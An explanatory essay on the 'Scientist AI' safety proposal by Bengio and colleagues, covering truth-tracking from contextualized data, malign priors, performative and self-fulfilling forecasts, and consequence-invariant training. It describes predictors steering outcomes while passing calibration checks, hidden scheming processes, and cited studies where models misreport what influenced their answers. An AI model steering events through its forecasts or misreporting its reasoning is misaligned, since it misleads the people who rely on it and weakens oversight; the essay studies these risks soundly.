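Suppose a member of the Society would publish the claim with probability 0.909 if it were true and 0.900 if it were false. These invented numbers fit a group that repeats its beliefs whatever the evidence. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1.01, so the published page is almost no evidence either way. Measurements of falling objects at the poles and the equator, which enter the dataset as facts, have a ratio much further from 1, so they determine whether the claim is judged true.

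A flood of such pages could still mislead the Predictor. On the same numbers, if it treated a thousand of them as independent evidence, it would multiply the odds of the claim by 1.01 a thousand times, which is a factor of about 21,000. To avoid this, the Predictor has to find a common cause for the pages. In the interview, Bengio suggested that the better explanation is a group of people who share false beliefs for psychological and cultural reasons. Once the Predictor has that explanation, further copies barely change the odds. The labels on the data make this inference possible, but the Predictor still has to learn who is repeating whom.

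Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fact. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, although it is closer to a well-supported theory than to a direct measurement. Elsewhere they say that scientific theories should enter the data as things people have said. A claim wrongly labeled as fact could do more damage than a false web page, because the Predictor would treat it as an observation. They expect such mistakes to be rare and suggest checks to catch suspicious records, but they do not rule out attacks on the contextualization program.

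Moral claims always enter as statements somebody made, for example "a certain person said torture is wrong." The accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false, and the authors don't guarantee that the system would arrive at moral truth.

Contextualization does not remove the ability to imitate, either. Bengio and colleagues argue that the records keep everything an ordinary language model learns from, so a good Predictor could still work out what a given person would write next. A user asks for such a prediction by wording a question as a communication act. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should accept only factual questions and refuse questions about how agents would behave. Otherwise a user could ask, as a factual question, what an expert chemist would do to make LSD.

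### Why the authors expect facts to win

A Predictor could give the flat-Earth claim a probability, as the rule requires, but then ignore it and explain every record by the speaker's habits. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will not, mainly because facts usually cause claims and one fact can explain many of them. If a compound has a certain property, that fact explains laboratory reports, textbooks and patents in several languages. An explanation based on speakers' habits would need a separate part for each, so a prior that favours simplicity would count against it. Facts also constrain one another. When two people contradict each other, the records of what they said can both be true, but at most one of their claims can be.

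*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) supports part of this argument in a toy world where each subject has one correct attribute. Some of the training examples contain a wrong attribute, and true statements tend to appear near other true statements. A language model can predict the rest of a passage better if it infers early on whether the passage is truthful. So tracking truth helps a model predict text even in ordinary training, at least where truthful statements cluster together.

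*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested the idea on mathematics. Small language models learned from problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that merely reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0 percent. When every error followed from one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8 percent, and smaller models gave it even less. The models had therefore learned no preference for the truth over a consistent falsehood, although they slightly favoured the truth over one false rule of a different kind. Two further experiments failed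 to confirm that compression caused the models to favour correct answers.

These results weaken the general claim that training favors truth because truth compresses better. They matter less for the flat-Earth case, where direct measurements contradict the false theory. Krestnikov's training data contained the correct and false rules equally often, with no outside evidence to distinguish them. The hard cases for Scientist AI are consistent falsehoods in subjects where the dataset contains only what people have said.

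LawZero's list of research papers includes no experiment that trains a model on contextualized data. In the interview, Bengio said LawZero hopes to continue training an existing model on such data with the new objective, and to measure whether the model becomes less deceptive without losing capability.

The closest published work adds information about sources to ordinary text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each document's web address in front of it. This sped up training, and adding a suitable address to a prompt could steer the finished model. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, so a model can gain from a label without knowing anything about the source. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages,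 that models trained with source information were worse at inferring hidden meaning from short prompts, though they caught up on longer ones. That could be a problem for a system that must answer short factual questions with no source attached. Neither paper separated claims from facts or required the model to estimate whether a claim was true.

### Whether factual wording keeps its meaning

Thermometers give sentences about temperature a fixed meaning, but nothing comparable exists for sentences about motives, private beliefs or much of history. Suppose a minister resigns and every source gives ill health as the reason. The hidden statement "the minister resigned because of ill health" is supposed to be about the minister. During training, however, it could come to mean "well-informed sources agree that the minister resigned because of ill health", which would explain the records just as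 well. A user who asked why the minister resigned would then learn only what well-informed sources agree on.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words appear throughout the dataset, in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. Giving one group of sentences a special meaning would make the model's account of language longer, and a better explanation of the data would have to offset the added length. They also point out that existing language models understand language well.

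That competence has gaps, as Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) show in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. When the researchers negated a question, recent models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, for example naming Madrid when asked which city is not the capital of Spain. A new training objective reduced these failures, so the gap may not be permanent. But a Predictor whose probabilities for a statement and its negation did not add up to one would not match any posterior, and its factual wording would not be reliable.

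The authors concede that a Predictor skilled with language may still not interpret statements as intended. They treat correct interpretation as a premise to test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask what is true or what somebody said. Where the meaning is unclear, they want the Predictor to give an uncertain answer or the system to withhold one. This fallback works only if the Predictor's uncertainty includes the possibility of a misreading, and a Predictor that confidently took "true" to mean "what well-informed sources agree on" would show no doubt. The authors add that scattered misreadings are not enough to cause the harms they have in mind, which would require many misreadings that all favour the same harmful outcome.

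### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if the words mean what they should, the network may contain information that its answers leave out. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. A model trained to predict what people say may represent the truth internally and still answer as a person would. Its developers cannot simply train it to report what it represents internally, because they have no examples labelled with that information.

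Experiments show that current models are unreliable even about what influenced their own answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compares the actual effect of outside information on models' answers with the models' own accounts of that effect. GPT-5 mini credited a suggestion in 71 percent of the cases where it had affected the answer, but also in 65 percent of the cases where it had not. When an answer key in the model's instructions influenced the answer, GPT-5 mentioned the key in none of 8 cases and GPT-5 mini in none of 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro was accurate about the answer key, but credited only 8 percent of the suggestions that had influenced it.

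None of these models learned from contextualized data, and the authors think their design would do better. In the original problem, a model's hidden variables have no names, so nobody knows where to look for its beliefs. The hidden variables in Scientist AI are ordinary sentences, so a user can ask about them directly. The loss also penalizes the Explainer for offering a plausible reason that does not support the conclusion, because such a reason makes the Predictor's probabilities inconsistent.

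*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that could help check this. It first assumes that a model's responses to different instructions all depend on one hidden number, the model's degree of belief, and then tests whether two numbers explain the responses better. If two numbers were needed to explain a Predictor's answers to differently worded questions, that would be a warning that the answers did not come from a single belief.

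If the Predictor matched the posterior on every question, its answers would be right and its internal beliefs would not matter. A real network falls short of the posterior, so they do matter, and Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully solved this problem. The network may contain beliefs that it cannot put into words, and epistemic caution does not detect them because it compares only the answers. Their remaining worry is a process inside the network that pursues its own ends while giving coherent explanations. They argue that such a process would either show up in those explanations or have to keep producing coordinated errors about harm. Their theorem about dangerous Predictors is meant to show that such errors are improbable.

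### Whether the prior is neutral

All of this takes the posterior as the standard of honesty, so a bad prior would undermine it. The prior is supposed to favour short theories and ignore what would happen if people acted on a theory's predictions. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues discussed an objection, which they credit to Christiano in 2016, that some theories could explain the data and also carry hidden goals. A short program can describe simple laws that produce a whole universe, in which intelligent beings might evolve. If those beings wanted to influence anyone who relied on such programs, they could produce accurate predictions for a long time and then a false one when it mattered. The theory would fit all the data so far, and it might be short.

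The first reply to the objection was that an agent makes a theory longer, which lowers its prior weight. Adding ten bits of instructions for an agent divides that weight by 1,024, and elaborate scheming would take many more bits. This reply works if the agent is added to an honest theory. In the objection, however, the agent arises from a theory that may be shorter than the honest one to begin with. If it is ten bits shorter, the same arithmetic favours it by a factor of 1,024. Length also depends on the language in which the theories are written, so the choice of language can change which theory is favoured.

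Their other reply in 2025 was that a network with limited computing power would predict less accurately elsewhere if it used some of that power to plan a takeover. This is a better answer to the objection, since simulating a universe full of scheming beings would take far more computing power than any real network has. But it covers only the network's approximation of the posterior, because the exact posterior, which defines an honest answer, has no such limit. They said that the threat needed more research.

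The 2026 paper adds that a posterior can contain theories about malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If such a theory became dominant, people could find it by asking the system to explain the data. The system would also become more careful, because the theory would predict the harm the agent will do. This makes sense for an agent within the world the theory describes, such as a criminal or a rogue AI, but it does not answer Christiano's case, in which the agent shapes the theory's predictions and could make a harmful action look harmless. The posterior would then be wrong about harm, and a Predictor that matched it would be honest by the paper's definition but still unsafe. Bengio and colleagues' safety case requires a neutral prior and dataset, among other things, and does not cover deliberate tampering with either.

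## Why aiming at truth does not by itself rule out steering

A Predictor that matches the posterior reports what the data support, but people who read its answer may act on it and change the facts. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a certain bank will suffer a run, and depositors read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a formula for how the depositors might react. If the newspaper publishes the probability $q$, the actual probability of a run becomes:

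$$f(q) = q - \tfrac{3}{2}(q - 0.1)(q - 0.6)(q - 0.9)$$

If the newspaper publishes 0.3, the actual probability is about 0.25, and if it publishes 0.7, the actual probability is about 0.72. Only 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 turn out exactly right. A forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it is a *fixed point*. All three would be true, so requiring the forecast to be true does not settle whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

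### What scoring by results rewards

A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected grade by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if any other report has a worse expected grade. A common example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast $q$ and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.25 from reporting 0.9.

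If the true probability is $p$, the expected Brier loss has two parts:

$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The squared term is the forecaster's error, which an accurate report reduces to zero. The remainder, $p(1-p)$, comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and is there even when the forecast is perfect. It is 0.25 for an event with a probability of 0.5 and 0.0099 for one with a probability of 0.99. A forecaster usually can't change this part, but one whose words can raise the event's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 can cut the expected loss by 96 percent while still telling the truth.

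The bank example is worse, because the best score goes to a forecast that is also false. Publishing 0.1 or 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.09, and publishing 0.6 gives 0.24. Announcing that a run is certain raises its actual probability to 0.946 and gives a loss of only 0.054, the lowest available. To see why, replace $p$ with $f(q)$ and ask how the expected loss changes as the forecast rises:

$$2\,(q - f(q)) + (1 - 2q)\,f'(q)$$

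The term $2(q - f(q))$ pulls the forecast toward the truth. The term containing $f'(q)$, the rate at which the event's probability changes with the forecast, is present only because the forecast influences the event. When higher forecasts make the event more likely, this term pushes forecasts above one half further up and forecasts below one half further down. At a forecast of 0.9, the first term is zero and the second is about −0.51, so the forecaster gains by raising the forecast above the event's actual probability.

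Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem for some reactions, even when there is only one fixed point. In 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes, the forecast with the best expected Brier score was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed rule can make the error arbitrarily small if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events, but no proper rule can do this for three or more outcomes. When there are several fixed points, the special rule still favours either the highest or the lowest. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

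A system that maximizes its accuracy after release therefore has an incentive to steer, even though its target is truth. Bengio and colleagues (2025) also warned that good strategies for long-term accuracy might involve making the world more predictable. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, mentions the extreme case, that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one".

Hudson describes several ways developers could end up with such a system without intending to. A model may learn to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers may keep whichever models prove most accurate in use. A model trained only on historical data may also behave differently once its answers influence events. This last possibility is hard to rule out from the training score. Nobody can change past events, so a model that reports its beliefs and a model that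 looks for answers it can make come true may score equally well on historical data.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Hudson also gives an example with no fixed point. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70 percent. One type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without the extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. No forecast for these patients can be accurate, because any forecast above 70 percent lowers their risk to 20 percent and any other forecast leaves it at 90 percent. A forecaster who minimizes the expected Brier loss will predict exactly 70 percent, which is just low enough to prevent the extra care, and 90 percent of these patients will die.

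The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one if the patient gets extra care and one if not. The correct answers are 20 and 90 percent whatever anyone announces, because the announcement affects the patient only through the choice of treatment. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that splitting the question guarantees a correct forecast if the conditions cover every way the forecast can affect the outcome.

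Scoring these forecasts brings back the incentive to mislead, since the hospital sees only the result of the treatment it chose. Honest answers lead to extra care and an expected Brier loss of 0.16. Suppose the forecaster instead says 90 percent without extra care and 95 percent with it. The hospital then withholds the care, so the false figure of 95 percent is never tested, and the accurate forecast of 90 percent has an expected loss of only 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot, in general, remove this incentive. Paying the forecaster according to how well the patient does would give it a reason to recommend the right treatment, but it would also reward the forecaster for outcomes in the world, and somebody would have to specify which outcomes are good.

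Hudson's solution is to make forecasters compete. Two or more of them answer every question, and each receives their own score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s(p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasters, and $s$ is a strictly proper score, with higher values better, for the forecast $p_i$ about the action taken. The resulting scores always add up to zero. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the hospital toward a predictable result, because the rivals' forecasts get easier too. Lying is also risky. If a liar forecasts 95 percent with extra care, an honest rival forecasts 20 percent, and the hospital goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment, it will provide the extra care. The liar then has an expected Brier loss of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the honest rival.

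Hudson proves that with competitive scoring and suitable decision rules, when no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, the decision maker takes the action they would have chosen if they had known the true probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. No other kind of scoring rule can achieve this without treating some outcomes as better than others. Hudson then tested competitive scoring on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training signal included each prediction's effect on the decision, so networks trained with an ordinary score learned to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions, and their accuracy across all actions fell. Competitive scoring prevented networks from learning to steer and reduced steering in those that had already learned it.

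The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, that the decision maker sticks to a known rule for combining their reports, and that the list of actions is detailed enough. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, for example, the forecast can still influence which dish they order. The forecasters have no incentive to be exact about actions that nobody takes, though Hudson shows that choosing actions partly at random can provide one.

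Another solution, proposed by Boeken and colleagues, is to estimate $p(1-p)$ and subtract it, so that only the forecaster's error counts. This removes the reward for making events predictable. But the estimate needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a particular bank provides only one. The three fixed points in the bank example would also score equally well.

### Answers that nobody reads

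An older remedy prevents the scored answers from having any influence. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering system whose answers a random device occasionally erases before anyone reads them. The developers score only the erased answers, by comparing them with what then happens. People read the other answers, but those earn no score, so the system gains nothing from their effects. It scores best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the answer. Scoring is slow, however. If the device erases one answer in a thousand, the developers need about a thousand questions for each score.

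The 2025 version of Scientist AI uses the same idea without the random device. Bengio and colleagues suggested wording a question so that it assumes the system's output has no influence on the world, for example because somebody deletes it at once. A second copy of the system would then estimate whether showing people the answer might cause harm.

But people want forecasts for the world in which they read them. In the hospital example, if nobody reads the forecast, the patient gets no extra care, so the correct answer to the counterfactual question is a 90 percent chance of death. When the doctors read it, they provide the care and the chance falls to 20 percent. The forecast is a useful warning, but it is 70 percentage points higher than the patient's actual risk. This gap would tend to grow as people came to depend on the system. If banks and governments used it for planning, a forecast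 that assumed nobody saw its answers would describe an economy in which they had just lost a tool they relied on.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point out that ignoring one system's output doesn't remove other AI systems that try to anticipate it, so the fixed points can return through them. They conclude that the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI. That world would be even less like the one its users live in.

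### Released answers as interventions

The 2026 version of Scientist AI predicts the world in which people do read the answer. It treats releasing the answer as an *intervention*, which in the study of causes means setting a quantity from outside rather than observing it. When a well-informed analyst publishes a 0.9 probability of a bank run, that is evidence that the bank's accounts look bad. But if somebody sets the published number to 0.9, the number is not evidence about the accounts and only affects what depositors do next. Bengio and colleagues write the intervention as $\mathrm{do}(\text{answer} = q)$ and require that adding it to a question change the Predictor's probabilities for later events but never for past ones.

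The Predictor can then estimate the probability of a run if the newspaper publishes 0.1, if it publishes 0.6, and so on. Each of these probabilities has one correct value, so the training target stays unique. Only the choice of which number to publish is still ambiguous.

The design also stops training from rewarding influence. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and when training simulates the effects of a released answer, no signal flows back through that answer into the Predictor. With a Brier loss, this would remove the term containing $f'(q)$ and leave only the term that moves the answer toward the truth. The results of real releases may enter the dataset for a later training run, but the developers may not use them to select Predictors. This rules out selection by developers, one of Hudson's routes to steering, though customers could still favour the product with the best record.

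A forecast can still influence the outcome when the forecaster isn't rewarded for that influence. Oesterheld and colleagues study procedures that repeatedly adjust a forecast to match the probability that the previous forecast produced. In the bank example, a procedure that starts at 0.5 settles at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 settles at 0.9. Neither run is designed to favour a bank failure, but the starting point determines whether the bank will probably fail.

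### Who chooses among fixed points

In the 2026 design, the Scaffold makes this choice. It looks for a number $q$ that satisfies:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate and $\widetilde{Q}$ is the answer the Scaffold releases, so $q$ must be a fixed point according to the Predictor's estimate. If the Predictor predicted the depositors' reactions exactly, the solutions in the bank example would be 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An audited rule that favoured the answer with the lowest predicted harm would pick 0.1.

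Publishing 0.1 rather than 0.9 is still steering, since it will probably save the bank, but the steering happens in readable code rather than in the Predictor. This arrangement works well when people agree on which outcome is worse, but less well for the two self-fulfilling election forecasts, where a rule about harm would either not determine which forecast to publish or favor one outcome.

An example from the 2026 paper shows how much freedom fixed points can leave. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and its chance of moving up equals the released forecast whenever that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A system that forecast 3/4 whenever the number was below some target and 1/4 whenever it was above could raise the number from 50 below the target to the target in about 100 steps. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, so a calibration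 check would not detect the steering. Ruling out this kind of steering requires a condition on the Predictor or its training beyond accuracy, which consequence-invariance is meant to supply.

When there is no fixed point, the paper allows the Scaffold to release the number that comes closest to satisfying the condition. In the hospital, that number is 70 percent. With that forecast, patients get no extra care and 90 percent of them die, which leaves a gap of 20 points. Any higher number brings extra care and a gap of at least 50 points. The Scaffold would therefore release the same harmful forecast as a system that maximized accuracy after release. The Guardrail might not stop this forecast, because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it. If the hospital provides no extra care without a forecast, the patients are equally likely to die either way. A rule that put survival first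 could release a number above 70 percent, but that forecast would be badly wrong.

It would be better to release both conditional forecasts, 20 percent with extra care and 90 percent without. The design has an advantage here over a forecaster scored on results, because training never rewards the Predictor for what the hospital does next and so gives it no reason to make the extra care look harmful. But a person or a rule in the Scaffold has to detect that the original question needs splitting.

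The objection that the 2025 version predicts the wrong world does not apply in the same form to the 2026 version, but the newer design depends on knowing how people will react to the system's answers, and there are no examples of that before the first release. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to assume that future events follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones, so it could learn from how depositors reacted to other people's earlier forecasts. They also suggest adding results from toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes to the dataset. The Predictor would learn little from either source about how markets would treat a forecaster that people trusted more than any before it. It could misjudge those reactions badly at first, although records of real releases would help later versions improve.

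## Having no goals and no persistent state

The ban on rewarding a Predictor for its influence is part of a broader claim that Scientist AI has no goals at all. Assessing that claim requires a definition of a goal. The safety case starts from decision theory, the study of choice, which defines a rational agent as anything that behaves as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose the actions that best serve those preferences. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues loosened this definition into three "pillars of agency", each of which a system can have to varying degrees.

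### The three pillars of agency

Loss of control requires three pillars: affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness. To illustrate affordances, Fornasiere and colleagues compare a scale, which can only display weights, with a language model that has internet access and can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers memory as well as knowledge and reasoning.

Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger requires broad knowledge, affordances (the means to act) and goal-directedness, so removing any one of them should prevent most of it. A self-driving car, for instance, has a goal and can act on it, but it knows little about anything except driving. Scientist AI restricts both affordances and goal-directedness. By their argument one restriction would be enough, but they want redundancy in a safety design.

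Scientist AI's proponents define a goal-directed agent as one that "breaks an a priori symmetry", meaning that it prefers one of two otherwise equivalent outcomes. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic score has no goal, they argue, because its objective follows from the observations alone. Giving one class twice the weight in training would introduce a preference.

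The action with a harm probability of 0.12 shows what such a preference does to an answer. If training counts every harmful case twice, the best score goes to the answer

$$\frac{2 \times 0.12}{2 \times 0.12 + 0.88} \approx 0.21$$

A developer might well want that bias in a safety check. In the Scientist AI design, the Predictor should still output 0.12, and the extra caution should go in the Scaffold's threshold, which people can read and change.

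### Four things a system can lack

"No goals" can mean that training never rewards outcomes in the world, or that the finished network doesn't pursue any. The safety case also cites the lack of memory between queries and the lack of power to act. These are separate properties, and the 2025 and 2026 papers use them differently.

| What is missing | Role in the 2025 paper | Role in the 2026 paper |
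|---|---|---|
| A reward for outcomes in the world | One safeguard among several | A formal requirement on training |
| A goal in the trained network | A property the design should guarantee | A conclusion that holds with high probability, given assumptions |
| Memory between queries | Part of the argument that the system has no goals | "A further mitigation" |
| Power to act | One of the two restricted pillars | Restricted for the Predictor, while the Scaffold may act |

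The biggest change from the 2025 paper concerns memory. That paper argued that a goal is an arbitrary choice of what to value, so a system needs a persistent state to keep track of that choice and pursue it. It therefore proposed sending every query to a "fresh instance". Identical queries would get identical answers, and any working memory used to read a long question would be reset before the next one.

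This argument leaves out the network's learned settings, which stay the same from one query to the next. The 2025 paper mentions chess networks that propose a move instantly. Such a network can choose well from the current position without remembering earlier moves, and every move still serves the goal of winning. Similarly, a Predictor whose settings led it to understate one kind of risk would understate it in every fresh instance.

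The lack of memory blocks some strategies. A Predictor with no record of earlier queries cannot keep track of which user it has misled, or behave well for a thousand queries and then change. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define statelessness as the property that an answer depends only on the current query, with no writable memory that lasts between queries. They claim only that it helps against strategies that need such a memory.

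The restriction on affordances also protects less than it seems to, because people and programs act on the probabilities the system outputs, and errors in those probabilities could favour a particular outcome. If Scientist AI checks the actions of a powerful agent, a single probability can decide whether an action goes ahead. The 2025 paper argues that the system has no freedom in what it outputs, because each question has one correct probability. That is true of the exact posterior, but a real network makes errors. The 2026 paper accepts that the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor is not, for example when the Scaffold also consults an agentic model.

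Developers cannot directly make a trained network free of goals. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a randomly initialized network has no coherent goals and that the ideal it is trained toward has none either, which leaves the risk that it acquires some during training. Their main protection against this is controlling what training rewards.

### What training may not reward

The plain version of consequence-invariance applies to the training objective, the rule that updates the network, and the rule for choosing which saved copy to keep. None of these may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor because of what its released answers bring about. The ban covers predicted and desired consequences as well as real ones, so it excludes training a Predictor on how well its answers turn out in a simulation of the world, even if nobody releases those answers.

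The Predictor still has to learn about consequences. Suppose an engineer asks how likely a town is to flood if a dam opens its gates, and the posterior probability is 0.2. Training is allowed to penalize an answer of 0.01 for being far from 0.2, but not for leading the engineer to open the gates and flood the town.

Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to keep these apart, which splits the objective in two:

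$$J(Q) = J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}}; D_n) + J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}}; \mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

Here $Q_{\text{past}}$ contains the Predictor's beliefs about the dataset and the mechanisms that explain it, and $Q_{\text{future}}$ contains its forecasts, including forecasts of the effects of its own answers. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for "stop-gradient", a standard programming device that lets the second term use the beliefs without changing them. The Predictor would learn how rivers behave from the data and derive the flood forecast from those beliefs, and the forecast could not alter them.

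### Shuffling the future

The formal version puts the 2025 definition of a goal in mathematical terms. If having a goal means breaking a symmetry between outcomes, then training without a goal should treat equally probable futures alike.

Imagine a list of all possible worlds, each complete with its past and future. A *shuffle* $\sigma$ swaps worlds one for one. It must leave every world's past as it was, and it must preserve the prior, so that every event $E$ has the same prior probability as the event it turns into:

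$$P_0(\sigma E) = P_0(E)$$

Any Predictor $Q$ has a shuffled version, which answers each question the way $Q$ would answer the question's shuffled counterpart:

$$(\sigma Q)(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

For a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow, one shuffle $\sigma$ swaps heads and tails. If $Q$ gives heads a probability of 0.7 and tails 0.3, then $\sigma Q$ gives heads 0.3. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if no shuffle changes its answers, so here it must give each side a probability of 0.5. If the coin is known to land heads 90 percent of the time, no such swap exists because heads and tails have different probabilities, so the definition does not require equal answers.

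An objective is consequence-invariant if it always gives a Predictor and its shuffled version the same loss. For the fair coin, the squared distance from 0.5 qualifies, since it is 0.04 for both Predictors' forecasts, 0.7 and 0.3. If a developer who wanted heads subtracted a tenth of the forecast from the loss, the two losses would be −0.03 and 0.01, and they would differ because of the developer's preference.

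The training process must be symmetric too. If $\nu(Q' \mid Q)$ is the probability that a training step turns the Predictor $Q$ into $Q'$, the requirement is:

$$\nu(Q' \mid Q) = \nu(\sigma Q' \mid \sigma Q)$$

Training must be as likely to move a forecast of heads from 0.7 to 0.6 as from 0.3 to 0.4.

The exact posterior is consequence-invariant. A shuffle changes neither the dataset nor any prior probability, so the ratio that defines the posterior stays the same. A Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also invariant, so invariance does not guarantee accuracy. An untrained network almost certainly is not, because its random errors favour some outcomes over others. The paper therefore applies the requirement to training rather than to every Predictor along the way.

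They call the requirement strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour, and say they may eventually want to relax it. They argue that any objective that favours a Predictor for bringing about one of two equally probable futures would break the formal rule. But they leave the exact relation between the plain and formal versions to future work, so a developer who follows the plain rule cannot yet conclude that the formal one holds. A symmetric update rule may also be harder to achieve than a symmetric loss, because a real network may learn faster about outcomes that resemble its data than about equally probable ones that don't.

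### The random walk

The random walk that showed how correct forecasts can steer also shows what invariance adds. There, any released forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the chance that a number $z$ moves up by one rather than down. Let the number start at 0, and write each forecast as one half plus a push $b(z)$:

$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = \tfrac{1}{2} + b(z)$$

Now apply a shuffle that reverses every random bit behind the number's movements and turns every released forecast $q$ into $1-q$. Each path becomes its mirror image, so a climb to 50 turns into a fall to −50. If the prior treats all possible released forecasts as equally likely, the shuffle preserves it. A consequence-invariant Predictor must then satisfy:

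$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = Q(\text{down} \mid -z) = 1 - Q(\text{up} \mid -z), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b(-z) = -b(z)$$

A Predictor could steer toward 50 with a push of +1/4 everywhere below 50 and −1/4 everywhere above it. Its push at 10 is +1/4, so invariance requires a push of −1/4 at −10. But its push at −10 is also +1/4, so it violates invariance.

A Predictor could still do a great deal of steering. It could control how far the number ends up from 0, but not in which direction, by pushing the number up between 0 and 50, down above 50, down between −50 and 0, and up below −50. The number would leave 0 in a random direction and usually settle around 50 or −50, with equal chances of each.

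Bengio and colleagues state that, in general, the symmetry does not protect against a target that it leaves unchanged. Their example is a Predictor that pushes the number toward 0 from both sides. If every forecast were one half, the number would be about 80 away from 0 on average after 10,000 steps. With the strongest allowed push toward 0, it would be within 3 of 0 more than 95 percent of the time, and the Predictor would still pass the mirror test.

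Some worrying goals are symmetric in this way. Scoring forecasts on their results creates an incentive to make the world predictable, and a system with that goal wouldn't care whether the number ended up high or low. The mirror alone does not exclude this goal, but the plain requirement excludes the reward that would teach it, and other shuffles might expose it.

The paper's other stated limit is the number of such shuffles. Protection grows with the number that turn a target into a different, equally probable outcome, and a shuffle counts only if the Predictor's question language can express that outcome. The paper does not analyse how often this holds. For the event that an AI disables its off switch, many other sets of worlds may have the same prior probability, but most would be jumbles that no question of reasonable length could describe.

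The result also depends on the assumption about released forecasts. The paper notes that if the prior had put all its weight on one set of self-fulfilling forecasts, a Predictor giving exactly those forecasts would match the posterior and count as invariant. Neutrality is relative to a prior, as the words "a priori" in the 2025 definition suggest.

Another example in the paper avoids this assumption. The number is a position on a circle, like that of a clock hand, and is spun to a random position after the Predictor's release. Every position is then equivalent, so an invariant Predictor cannot aim for three o'clock. At most it could push the hand in one direction, equally hard from every position.

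### A chess engine and a classifier of chess moves

After Bengio and colleagues posted a summary of the 2025 paper on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, the user Raymond D challenged its chess example. Raymond D argued that anyone could train a network only to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become an agent if people labeled its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", without having to change the network.

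Suppose the classifier learns from an archive of finished games and returns the probability that a move leads to a win. It meets the plain requirement, since its predictions cannot change games that are already over. But if one line of code is added that always plays the move with the highest probability, the combined system plays to win. So the objection is right that the same network can be described as harmless or as half of an agent.

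But the line of code could instead play the move with the lowest grade. The classifier would return the same grades, and the combination would play to lose. An engine trained by reward to win, with that reversing line in place throughout training, would learn to give its best moves the lowest grades. A later reply in the LessWrong thread uses this difference as the test of a dangerous agent. Such an agent's outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, so they have to change when people plan to respond differently. An oracle's answers depend on a criterion such as truth, which stays the same whatever people do with the answers, though the reply sets aside self-fulfilling answers.

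By this test the classifier is not an agent, but its user can easily build one from it. If the grades came from an engine that had learned by being rewarded for winning, the classifier would learn that goal-directed system's judgement without ever receiving a reward itself.

### Old questions and saved notes

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily reward a system for influencing events. Suppose developers use it to train a forecaster on questions that are already resolved, such as who won past elections, hiding the results and rewarding accuracy. The training maximizes a reward, but no forecast can affect an election that is over. Fornasiere and colleagues want to exclude feedback that depends on the effects of the system's estimates, and this forecaster gets none.

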